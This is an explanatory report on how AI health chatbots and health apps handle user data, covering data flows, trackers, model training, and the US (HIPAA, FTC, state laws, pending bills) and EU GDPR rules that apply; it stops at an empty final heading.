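# Privacy and security of AI health chatbots and mobile health apps: risks, user attitudes and regulation

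## Health chatbots, health apps and where the data goes

Mobile health apps (mHealth apps) are phone apps that collect or use information about a person's body, mind or care, such as step counters, period trackers, pill reminders and blood-sugar diaries. Health chatbots are programs that answer health questions in conversation. Some companies build chatbots specifically for health, but many people ask a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users of these apps and chatbots share information they would otherwise tell a doctor, and the company that receives it is usually not a doctor, a hospital or an insurer. In the United States, HIPAA, the 1996 law whose rules protect medical information, applies to certain health organisations and their contractors but not to most other companies.

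OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put the daily figure at more than 40 million. By July the weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and "health and wellness" probably includes workout plans as well as biopsy results, but even a heavily discounted figure would be very large.

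### Four kinds of product

Products that look alike on a phone screen can send data to quite different places.

An mHealth app without AI stores what the user enters and gives it back as charts, totals or reminders. Its forms have fixed fields, so the developer learns only the details those fields cover. *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data privacy, explains that in older health tools a web form sends the entries to a server, which applies rules that human experts wrote in advance.

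An app built around a health chatbot, such as a conversational symptom checker or a therapy-style companion, lets people type anything, so they type more than a form would ask for. The developer usually rents the language model that writes the replies from a larger company, which then receives the text too.

One company normally runs both the app and the model of a general chatbot. A user's health questions are in the same account as their chats about recipes and work emails, unless they use a health space, a separate area with its own data terms for health conversations and connected medical records.

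A clinic's or insurer's chatbot may run on the same model as a consumer one but fall under different law. Most clinics and insurers are "covered entities" under HIPAA, and a company that handles patient data for them becomes a "business associate", which has to sign a contract accepting HIPAA's rules. OpenAI sells to both markets under similar product names. Its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, written for the version launched in January, explains that HIPAA does not apply to ChatGPT Health, the consumer product, while ChatGPT for Healthcare comes with the contracts that clinics and insurers need. The clinical product is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from 16 November 2026, introduced agents that operate a clinic's other software, and Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, named CVS Health and the insurer Cigna in connection with the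 release.

### The path of one message

When someone types "my test came back positive, what now?" into an app built around a health chatbot, the message usually takes a longer path than it would in any of the other three products.

On the phone, the text sits in the app's own storage and the user mostly controls it. But a third-party keyboard app can pass on keystrokes if the user has given it network access, and a phone backup may copy the chat history to Apple or Google.

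When a user sends a message, it goes to the app company's server. Encryption in transit means that the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can see that the phone contacted the app company but cannot read the message. The server then decrypts the message to process it. The app company keeps the text, normally in a database with an account name, an email address and a time. The cloud firm that provides the server also holds the text, usually stored in encrypted form. Neither layer of encryption stops the app company from reading the message. In *The health AI agent rush*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five health products that technology companies launched in early 2026. He found that all five companies mentioned encryption, but none used a kind that would prevent the company itself from reading users' data.

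The server then forwards the message to the outside model provider, along with the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and perhaps some profile details. The developer's system has to resend this material each time because a language model keeps nothing between requests. The sentence about a positive test does not name the test, but the conversation around it very likely does, and the model provider now has a copy of both. (With a general chatbot, the app company and the model provider are the same firm, so this transfer does not happen.) The reply comes back by the same route, and both companies may store it. A reply that opens with advice on telling recent sexual partners reveals about as much as the question did.

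A tracker is third-party code inside an app that sends another company data about the app's users or performance, for analytics, crash reports or advertising. Developers add trackers because they are cheap and show, for instance, which screen makes people give up. The data often goes straight from the phone to the tracker's owner, an analytics or advertising firm the user has probably never heard of, without passing through the app company's server. It normally leaves out what the user typed and records events instead, such as a device with a certain advertising identifier opening a screen called "positive result" at 11.40 at night. That can be enough for an advertiser to target the user.

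Health data can also leave a chatbot through connected apps. OpenAI said that third-party apps in the January version of ChatGPT Health stayed off until the user enabled them. An enabled app could then receive relevant parts of the health conversation, along with the user's IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location.

Copies of the conversation also build up in logs. The app company's servers record requests and errors, the model provider may keep recent requests to look for abuse, and a crash report can include a fragment of whatever the app was handling when it failed. The companies holding these copies are mostly the ones that already handled the conversation, but the copies do not appear in the chat window.

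Some of those companies also let employees or contractors read conversations, who may look at samples to judge the quality of replies or open a particular chat after a safety alert. Outsiders know little about how often this happens. For four of the five products Christakis examined, the companies described the limits on human access vaguely or not at all.

Writing a reply does not change the model. The company may later select stored conversations and use them to train a model, and deleting a chat after that does not remove its influence on the model. In July OpenAI ruled out training its main models on connected records, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's general setting. Conversations with no connected data were not exempt, so the sentence about the positive test, typed into an ordinary chat, followed the user's general setting. The exemption now looks narrower. *ChatGPT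 Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reported in November that conversations using connected health data also follow the user's training setting. The wording of OpenAI's health privacy notice is consistent with this, since it lets users choose whether their conversations and memories are used to train the models.

Users have to delete their health data in several places. Removing an app from a phone normally leaves the copy on the server. When a user disconnects a hospital account from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT already quoted from those records stays in the chats until the user deletes those chats. The user also has to delete saved memories (short notes that ChatGPT keeps to personalise later replies). In October 2026 OpenAI added "locked chats", which hide a conversation from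 the history behind a PIN, but locking a chat does not change its retention or training settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Users cannot delete a tracker firm's copy of their data through the chat window.

### How medical records reach a chatbot

A photo of the letter is enough to show a chatbot a test result. A newer option is a standing connection that brings in years of health records and keeps them up to date. This connection depends on a change in American law that had little to do with chatbots.

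The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 penalises "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law or a listed exception allows them. Health organisations must also maintain standard interfaces (APIs) that let one program request records from another in a predictable format. Before this, patients often struggled to get their full records. Some problems remain, and by February 2026 people had filed more than 1,600 complaints through the government's information-blocking portal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

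To connect a medical record to ChatGPT, the user opens the Health page, picks a hospital or clinic and signs in to its patient portal. Signing in authorises the release of the record. An intermediary company, b.well, then fetches the data and passes it to OpenAI. The record can include lab results, visit summaries and clinical history, or as OpenAI puts it, "anything that's in your record". American hospitals and practices run many separate portals, and intermediaries maintain the connections so that each chatbot company does not have to. Other chatbot companies use HealthEx, or the health information exchanges through which a state's hospitals already share records.

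After the sync there are at least two copies of the record, and for a time three. The hospital keeps the original, which HIPAA still protects. The intermediary, b.well, has a copy, which OpenAI's help page promised would be deleted when the user disconnected. The chatbot company has another, which falls largely outside HIPAA. The law permits this because the patient requests the transfer. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that patients always know what protection they give up when they move a record, and this is easy to misunderstand because the sign-in page belongs to their own hospital.

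Data from watches and fitness trackers takes a shorter route. Apple Health on the iPhone and Google's Health Connect on Android collect readings on the phone from many apps, and the user chooses which categories ChatGPT may read.

### The launches of 2026

Five companies introduced AI health tools in under three months. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Amazon opened its Health AI to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, on 22 January and widened access in March. Microsoft followed with Copilot Health on 12 March, and the AI search company Perplexity with Perplexity Health a week later. Christakis, who gives these dates, found much the same design in all five: records through an intermediary, links to wearables, a promise not to train on health data, and storage apart from ordinary chats. Christakis also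 describes all five as available only in the United States. That is true of the record connections, but OpenAI's first waitlist was also open to users in other countries, except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI has since changed its product the most. In January it presented Health as a separate space, where conversations could draw on a user's other chats but those chats could not use anything from Health. Only a small group of early users got access, and more than 70% of their health-related conversations took place outside Health. So when OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT to American adults on 23 July, on the web and on iPhones and iPads, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with permission. For example, ChatGPT can take a food allergy into account when someone is choosing a restaurant, without the user opening the Health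 page. By default ChatGPT shows a prompt before it uses the records, but a user can turn the prompts off by choosing "always allow".

This is more convenient, and it also takes away most of what made the January version easy to reason about. A user who had connected records then could assume that a chat about dinner had no access to them. Now that depends on a setting the user may have chosen months ago. (The release had a second difficulty. A day earlier a former Florida pastor had sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT and asked the court to halt Health until independent auditors had checked its safety, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reported.)

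OpenAI extended ChatGPT Health to more platforms in November. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) gave no release date on 17 November, but OpenAI's release notes announced the extension on 19 November, and by 24 November Schwartz (2026) had reported the Android release in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists the web, iOS, Android and the desktop app, for eligible users in the United States only. Health also works with "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September, which have their own cloud computer and continue tasks between conversations. According to Faisal, a dot can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. This means health data can be in use without the user sending a message, which was the first step in the path described above.

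Most of the 300 million weekly askers presumably type questions into ChatGPT with no record connected, and many live in countries where ChatGPT Health does not exist, so the figure should not be read as a count of these products' users. Christakis's main complaint is that the companies tied their stronger protections to record-sharing, when they could have offered a protected mode for the conversations people, including Europeans, were already having. This is slightly too broad for the January version of ChatGPT Health, which accepted conversations without connected records. It fits the July version better, because OpenAI attached its no-training promise to connected data.

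### Privacy and security

A privacy problem is a use of the data that somebody permitted but the user did not want or expect, such as a tracker reporting a screen name to an advertiser, a contractor reading a chat, or its use to train a model. The permission may come from terms the user accepted without reading, or from a developer's decision to add a piece of code. A security problem is access that nobody permitted, such as a thief copying the database or a stranger getting into the account with a reused password.

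People often confuse privacy with security, and so do companies when they answer a question about privacy by mentioning encryption. Encryption is mostly a security measure. It does a lot to stop thieves, but it doesn't stop a contractor from reading chats with the company's own keys. A company could also write a strict privacy policy and leave its database open to the internet. Each additional company that holds the text adds to both risks, because it has its own reasons to use the text and its own servers to defend. Christakis worries particularly about concentration, because a break-in at one hospital exposes that hospital's patients, while a break-in at a global chatbot company could expose people in dozens of countries at once.

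Both kinds of failure are worse for health data than for most other data a company might lose, because a diagnosis cannot be replaced the way a stolen password or card number can. If an employer, a former partner or a blackmailer learns that someone has HIV or bipolar disorder, they can still use that information a year later, and deleting the original message does not remove their copy. Health data can also expose relatives. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has an even chance of inheriting it, so a record that mentions a parent's diagnosis also reveals the risk to the patient's siblings, who did not choose to share it.

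## US law: what HIPAA covers and what applies outside it

In the United States, the legal protection of a diagnosis depends mostly on who holds it. HIPAA binds certain organisations and does not automatically cover information that leaves them, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls an entity-based framework. Health-law scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu gives an example in *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, published by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. A pharmacy must protect a customer's list of prescriptions, but HIPAA does not apply to the discount app where the customer looked for a coupon, even though the app can hold the same list.

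### Who HIPAA binds and what it requires

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes HIPAA's rules, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. HHS defines covered entities to include health insurers, company health plans, Medicare, Medicaid and clearinghouses, which convert health data into standard formats. Doctors, clinics, psychologists and pharmacies count only if they send information electronically in certain standard transactions, mainly insurance claims. A therapist who takes cash and never files an electronic claim can therefore be outside HIPAA. An app company is also outside HIPAA unless it works for a covered entity, even if its app looks medical.

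HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information that a covered entity or its business associate holds. A hospital may use PHI without asking the patient for treatment, payment and "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality reviews and staff training. CDC's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA)* lists 12 public-interest purposes that also don't require the patient's permission, such as disclosures that another law requires. Selling PHI or using it for most marketing requires the patient's written authorisation. For many uses other than treatment, staff must also limit the PHI they use to the "minimum necessary", according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

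The Privacy Rule also gives patients the right to get a copy of their records, normally within 30 days, and to request corrections. HHS planned to change parts of the rule in August 2026, according to a July advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic PHI, for example a risk analysis, locks on the server room and a log of who opened which record. Some measures are "required", but others, including encryption, are "addressable". An organisation must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable in its circumstances. If it is not, the organisation must document why and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

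HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* covers much more than hacking. Any use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows through a risk assessment that there is a low probability the data was compromised. The assessment must cover how identifiable the data was, who received it, whether they saw it and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. There are exceptions for honest mistakes among authorised staff and for recipients who could not have kept the information.

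After a breach, the covered entity must notify patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must also notify HHS within 60 days, as well as prominent local media if more than 500 of those people live in one state. It reports smaller breaches to HHS once a year. No notice is due if the organisation had encrypted the data to HHS's standard. When the breach happens at a business associate, that company has up to 60 days to tell the covered entity. If the business associate is an independent contractor, the covered entity's own 60 days usually start only when it is told, so a patient could wait almost four months.

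### The unfinished Security Rule revision

In January 2025 HHS proposed to remove much of the Security Rule's flexibility. The law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* calls the proposal the most significant revision in more than a decade. The proposal would end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures, make multi-factor authentication mandatory and expand encryption requirements. Organisations would also have to inventory their technology, map their networks and oversee business associates more closely.

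HHS has not adopted the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule. Its earlier agenda projected a final rule in May 2026, but it did not issue one that month. In July the government reclassified the project as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. Clark Hill thinks HHS may use the extra time to narrow the proposal. Congress could act first. The Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act, which has advanced in the Senate, would require multi-factor authentication, encryption and penetration testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform*. For now, the existing, less strict rule applies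 to hospitals that add chatbots to their systems.

### What a business associate contract changes

When a hospital puts a chatbot on its website, the outside company that supplies the model becomes the hospital's business associate. Their contract must specify what the company will do. The company is also directly liable for violating some of HIPAA's rules, so HHS can take action against it without going through the hospital.

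Whether a doctor may paste a patient's lab report into a chatbot depends more on the contract than on the software. Pasting it into a personal account on a consumer chatbot is probably an impermissible disclosure, and so a presumptive breach, but the doctor can use the same model under a hospital contract without breaking any rule.

HIPAA also restricts what the model company can do with the text. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), submitted to HHS, the privacy advocacy group EPIC explains that adding AI to a medical practice does not widen the permitted uses of PHI. Processing PHI through an AI system must still serve treatment, payment, operations or another use that HIPAA allows, unless the patient authorises it. A vendor therefore cannot train a consumer model on a hospital's chats unless one of these conditions is met.

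The main way around HIPAA's restrictions is to de-identify PHI, which HIPAA then no longer covers. A contract can allow the vendor to do this. One accepted method, "safe harbor", consists mainly of deleting 18 types of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates. In the other, "expert determination", a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Safe harbor suits tables better than conversations, because a message can identify its writer without including a name or number. For example, neighbours would recognise someone who wrote that they were "the only vet in our village".

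Patients cannot easily find out what a hospital chatbot does with their messages, because this is partly set out in a contract they have not signed and normally cannot see.

### When the patient moves the record

When an outside app receives a copy of a hospital record at the patient's request, HIPAA no longer protects that copy. According to HHS guidance on health apps, the hospital is not liable under HIPAA if the app later has a breach. If the app is the hospital's own, or a developer supplies it on the hospital's behalf, HIPAA still applies and the hospital could be liable.

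Hospitals generally cannot refuse the transfer, even if the app does not encrypt stored data or plans to share it for research. HHS suggests only that a hospital might want to warn a patient the first time they ask for an insecure transfer. (In 2020 a federal court narrowed patients' right to send records to third parties, in *Ciox Health v. Azar*, but the right survives for electronic copies of electronic health records.)

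The intermediaries that fetch records for chatbots, such as b.well, are harder to classify under HIPAA. HHS states that helping an individual get their own data does not by itself make a company a business associate. An intermediary working for the chatbot's user is therefore probably outside HIPAA for that work, even if it is a business associate when it works for hospitals.

### The Federal Trade Commission's two rules

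The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, is the main national regulator of companies that HIPAA does not cover. For example, the Florida insurer AvMed tells its members in its privacy notice that most third-party apps fall under the FTC Act.

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The standard example of deception is an app that promises not to share health data and then shares it. The FTC brought such a case against the discount app GoodRx in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum expects regulators to hold AI companies to their public statements about health data as well.

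This makes users' protection depend heavily on what companies promise. If a company discloses in its privacy policy that it shares data with advertisers, it is hard to accuse of deception, even if few people read the policy, and the FTC has to argue unfairness instead. A company can also promise less from now on, although the FTC has long taken the view that applying weaker terms to data the company already holds, without asking users, can be unlawful. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the act, and consumers cannot sue under it.

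The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is more specific and carries fines of more than $50,000 per violation, starting with the first. It dates from 2009 and covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record". The version the FTC adopted in April 2024 defines this as an electronic record of someone's health information that has the technical capacity to draw on multiple sources and is managed "by or primarily for the individual". The amendments clarified that services for tracking symptoms, medication, mental health, fertility or fitness can qualify. A mood diary that can sync with a sleep tracker is a personal health record even if the user never syncs it.

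The amended definition of a breach also includes a company's own unauthorised disclosures. If a period tracker sends its users' cycle data to an advertising firm without their authorisation, it must notify them within 60 days and identify the firm. If 500 or more people are affected, it must notify the FTC at the same time.

A chatbot service that combines hospital records with readings from a watch seems to fit the definition well. It is much less clear whether an ordinary chat account does when the user only types messages, without connecting any records or devices. The FTC also left "authorisation" undefined, so companies and the agency can still argue about whether a line in a privacy policy is enough. The FTC adopted the amendments by three votes to two. The dissenters thought it had exceeded the authority Congress gave it in 2009, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became its chairman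 in January 2025.

### State laws

Some states have passed laws that protect health data no matter who holds it. The strictest general one is Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023. It applies to businesses of any size that operate in the state or target its residents, and to any data that identifies someone's past, present or future health, including guesses a company makes from other data. A company needs consent to collect more data than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. A chatbot company can therefore collect a health question to answer it without asking for consent, but would probably need consent to train a later model on it.

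Washington's attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can sue through the state's consumer protection law. They must show an injury to "business or property", which may be hard for someone whose complaint is that an advertiser learned about their depression. Nevada has a similar law that gives individuals no right to sue.

Virginia's SB 754, in force since July 2025, is narrower than Washington's law. It prohibits obtaining, disclosing or selling identifiable reproductive or sexual health information without consent. Individuals can sue for their actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, which avoids much of the difficulty of suing in Washington.

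California instead extended its 1981 Confidentiality of Medical Information Act to certain software. The act now treats an app as a health care provider if its purpose is to hold medical information so that people can manage their health or treatment. Later amendments added apps marketed as mental health or reproductive health services. A patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving any loss. Because coverage depends on the product's purpose, a therapy app fits the law more easily than a general chatbot whose users happen to discuss therapy.

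Several states, including Utah and Illinois, have passed laws on AI and mental health. Utah's 2025 law covers chatbots that present themselves as providing therapy or that a reasonable person would think provide it. Their suppliers may not sell or share what users type or identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, such as sharing with contractors who need it to run the service. They also may not use conversations to target advertisements. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, also from 2025, focuses more on how therapy is provided than on data. It bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation.

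The patchwork of state laws is still growing, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states this year. In its earlier analysis, the think tank noted that some general privacy laws limit companies to data that is "necessary" for the service, and that if courts read that narrowly, the laws could prohibit training on health conversations even if a company's terms allow it.

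### One lab report in four places

Suppose that a woman in Seattle tests positive for chlamydia at a hospital, and that the result ends up in four places.

A test result in a hospital's patient portal is protected health information (PHI). If a receptionist who knows the patient opens it out of curiosity, this is presumptively a breach, and the hospital must notify the patient. The patient can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can require changes and impose a fine. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so any claim for damages would depend on state law.

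She then asks the hospital's own chatbot what the result means. The model company receives her question as a business associate, so HIPAA still applies. If the company used her question to target advertising, it could be directly liable, and the hospital could be liable too.

Next she connects the hospital account to a consumer chatbot. HIPAA doesn't cover the chatbot company's copy, but the FTC Act and Washington's act do, and the Health Breach Notification Rule probably does too, since the chatbot can draw on several sources. If the company sent her result to an advertising firm without authorisation, she should get a breach notice naming the firm. If the hospital were later hacked, she would get a HIPAA notice from the hospital, and the chatbot company would not have to notify her.

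Finally, she types the result into a therapy app because she is afraid to tell her husband. HIPAA does not apply because no covered entity sent the result to the app. If the app connects her with a licensed therapist who bills insurers, HIPAA covers the therapist's records. HIPAA's extra protection for a therapist's private session notes does not extend to the app's log. The Health Breach Notification Rule applies only if the app can also take in data from another source.

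| Where the result is | Main rules | Who enforces them | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital portal | HIPAA's Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Rules | HHS; state attorneys general | Complaint, breach notice, fines, corrective orders |
| Hospital's own chatbot | The same rules, plus the business associate contract | HHS, against the hospital or the vendor; state attorneys general | As above; the hospital can also enforce the contract |
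| Consumer chatbot she connected | FTC Act; probably the FTC's breach rule; Washington's act | FTC; Washington's attorney general; the patient | FTC order, fines under the breach rule, breach notice, private lawsuit |
| Therapy app | FTC Act; the breach rule if the app can draw on other sources; Washington's act | FTC; Washington's attorney general; the patient | As for the consumer chatbot, but a breach notice is less certain |

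If she lived in Virginia, she could probably also sue the chatbot company or the app under SB 754, because chlamydia is sexual health information. In California, the therapy app would probably count as a health care provider. Illinois might object to the therapy app itself, regardless of how it handled her data. In a state with no health-data law, her protection in the last two rows would depend largely on the FTC and on the companies' own promises.

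### Bills in Congress

Federal proposals range from a ban on particular sales to a whole second set of health privacy rules. None has become law.

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* is the bill in the U.S. Congress that deals most directly with health questions typed into AI systems. It would bar data brokers from selling or passing on health and location data, and bar anyone else from supplying such data to a broker. Its definition of health data covers inquiries about health, "including through prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". It makes exceptions for uses that HIPAA permits, newsworthy information and disclosures the person has authorised in writing. The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could all sue, and a violator could have to pay up to 15% of its parent company's annual revenue.

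The bill defines a data broker as a company that sells or provides access to data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A chatbot company could still use its own users' health questions to choose the advertisements it shows them, since it would not be passing the data to anyone else. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, describes the bill as also banning brokers from collecting the data, but the bill's text prohibits only selling it and passing it on.

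According to the U.S. Congress record, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House version on 25 June 2026, and Warren introduced the Senate version on 13 July. The House version was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate version to the Commerce Committee. Neither had a Republican among its original sponsors. An earlier version dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The trade the bill targets continues. In October, Scaturro and Zenda (2026) reported in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* that the FTC had barred one company from selling data about visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, but that little was stopping other companies from doing so.

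The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA) has better prospects. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it in November 2025, and the committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. It would cover health information in the hands of companies outside HIPAA. As Liu summarises it, people could see, correct and move their data, and have a company delete it within 30 days. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) sets out the other main provisions:

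- Companies could not keep health data beyond what is reasonably necessary, and would need written authorisation to sell it or use it for marketing.
- They could not hand it to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar order.
- HHS would have to write binding rules on how much data companies may use to train and run AI models, and review them at least every three years.
- Removing HIPAA's list of identifiers would no longer be enough to de-identify data, and re-identifying people would be illegal.

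Individuals could not sue under the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The committee reported the bill to the Senate on 4 August, and it is now on the calendar for a floor vote (U.S. Congress, 2026). If both chambers passed it, HHS would still have 18 months to write the rules.

The other live bills have made less progress. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on 9 July. It would require companies to get adults' consent before training on their conversations, limit targeted advertising based on chats, give users a right to delete their chats and let individuals sue. EPIC (2026) praises the act but helped write the model bill behind it, so its praise is not independent. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act has been in the Commerce Committee since March (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and training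 on minors' personal data, according to a summary from his office (Office of Senator Markey, *Youth AI Privacy Act*).

Senator Jerry Moran's general privacy bill, also from March, could reduce the protection some people have now. It would override many state privacy laws and allow no private lawsuits, according to Congress.wiki's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026*. If it overrode Washington's act, the woman in Seattle would be covered by a federal standard but lose her right to sue.

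### Should HIPAA extend to chatbots?

The case for extending HIPAA starts with the fact that a record loses protection when a patient connects it to a chatbot. EPIC complains more broadly that AI systems take in sensitive health information without adequate safeguards and might later disclose it to others. It argues that AI companies have strong reasons to collect as much personal information as they can, for training and targeted advertising, while some chatbots promise users confidentiality as if they were therapists. The simplest solution would be to add chatbot companies to the organizations HIPAA covers.

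That would bring real duties, above all on security and breach notices, but HIPAA fits these companies awkwardly. It lets organisations use PHI without consent for "operations", which include quality improvement, and a chatbot company could plausibly describe a lot of product development that way. Washington's act is stricter on this point, and HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue. HIPAA also depends on organisations knowing which of their records are medical. Hospitals know this, but a user might mention a rash to a general chatbot while discussing holiday packing, so the company would have to treat every conversation as medical or scan them all to find the ones that are.

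Supporters of new legislation would rather regulate health data itself than expand the list of entities HIPAA covers. HIPRA takes this approach while borrowing much of HIPAA's structure. Liu supports the aim but doubts the result. In April 2024 HHS gave extra protection to reproductive health information in medical records, and in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down nationwide. HIPRA would give HHS clearer authority than it had for that rule, but Liu still expects agencies that fear lawsuits to write narrow rules modelled on HIPAA, with the same default protection for a fertility log as for a step count. Liu would prefer duties that increase with how much the data reveals.

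Others give priority to the patient's right to move records. It took federal legislation to get hospitals to release records to the software patients chose, and HHS forbids hospitals to refuse because they distrust an app's privacy practices. If hospitals could vet the apps, or were liable for what happened to the records after release, they would have a defensible reason to start refusing again. The Future of Privacy Forum describes patients as the "arbiters" of their own data protection, though it doubts how well they understand the choice.

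A warning at the moment of transfer would ease some of those doubts without restricting anyone's right to move a record. Under the version of HIPRA that Cassidy introduced, companies receiving records through a patient's request would have had to tell the patient that HIPAA no longer protected the records, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* summary. It is a pity that the committee's rewrite dropped this requirement, because it would have cost little and did not depend on settling the larger argument. The warning would not have helped people who type their symptoms into a chatbot without connecting a record. They are probably the majority, and the rules on sale, advertising and training matter more to them than whether HIPAA follows a hospital's file.

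## European law: what the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects symptoms typed into a chatbot as well as hospital records. It covers almost any organisation that collects, stores, reads, deletes or otherwise processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company outside Europe has to comply if it offers its service to people in the EU. Individuals acting in their private lives are exempt, so someone who asks a chatbot about a sister's epilepsy has no duties under the GDPR, but the chatbot company does.

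Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and under a contract, much as a business associate does under HIPAA. When an app uses another company's language model, the app company is normally the controller and the model provider its processor. If the provider then trains its own model on users' text, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds. Developers also bear some responsibility for the trackers they include from other firms. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, held that the operator of a website with Facebook's "Like" button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook.

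### What counts as health data

Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, as is data on religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process data in these categories unless a listed exception applies. The regulation defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. A biopsy report clearly qualifies, but data from which a person's health must be inferred is harder to classify.

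The leading case began with a dispute between two German pharmacists. The owner of the Lindenapotheke pharmacy had sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon since 2017, and customers entered their name, address and product details when ordering. A competitor asked the courts to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data, and two courts agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court whether the order details counted as health data when the medicine needed no prescription. There was a reasonable argument that they did not, since people also buy painkillers for relatives or to keep at home. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the EU court went against the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges.

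The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the orders are health data. Its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), explains that an order links a person to a medicine and its uses, so something about their health can be deduced. A "certain degree of probability" is enough, and it does not matter whether the customer or somebody else will take the medicine. The pharmacy therefore needed its customers' explicit consent.

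Step counts are less clearly health data. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities advised that steps from a single walk, not combined with other data, were unlikely to be health data. A year of daily counts that shows a sharp, lasting drop is more likely to qualify, especially when combined with the user's age and heart rate. A chatbot connected to Apple Health can read the whole series, so its operator would be unwise to treat step counts as ordinary data.

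Whether a mood entry counts as health data also depends on context. "A bit flat today" reveals little in a general diary, but in an app that advertises help with depression it is very probably health data, as is the fact that the person has an account.

In the last case, the model infers a condition. From questions about thirst, tiredness and blurred vision, a chatbot may conclude that a user could have diabetes and save this as a memory. The court's reasoning in the pharmacy case covers such deductions, even if the user never mentioned diabetes. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court also held that the ban on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. A wrong guess about diabetes would therefore still be health data.

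Under the Meta judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. This is awkward for general chatbots, because a conversation about holiday packing that mentions a rash fits that description quite well. HIPAA would be hard to apply to such mixed conversations, but under the GDPR the uncertainty falls mainly on the company.

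### What a health chatbot has to do

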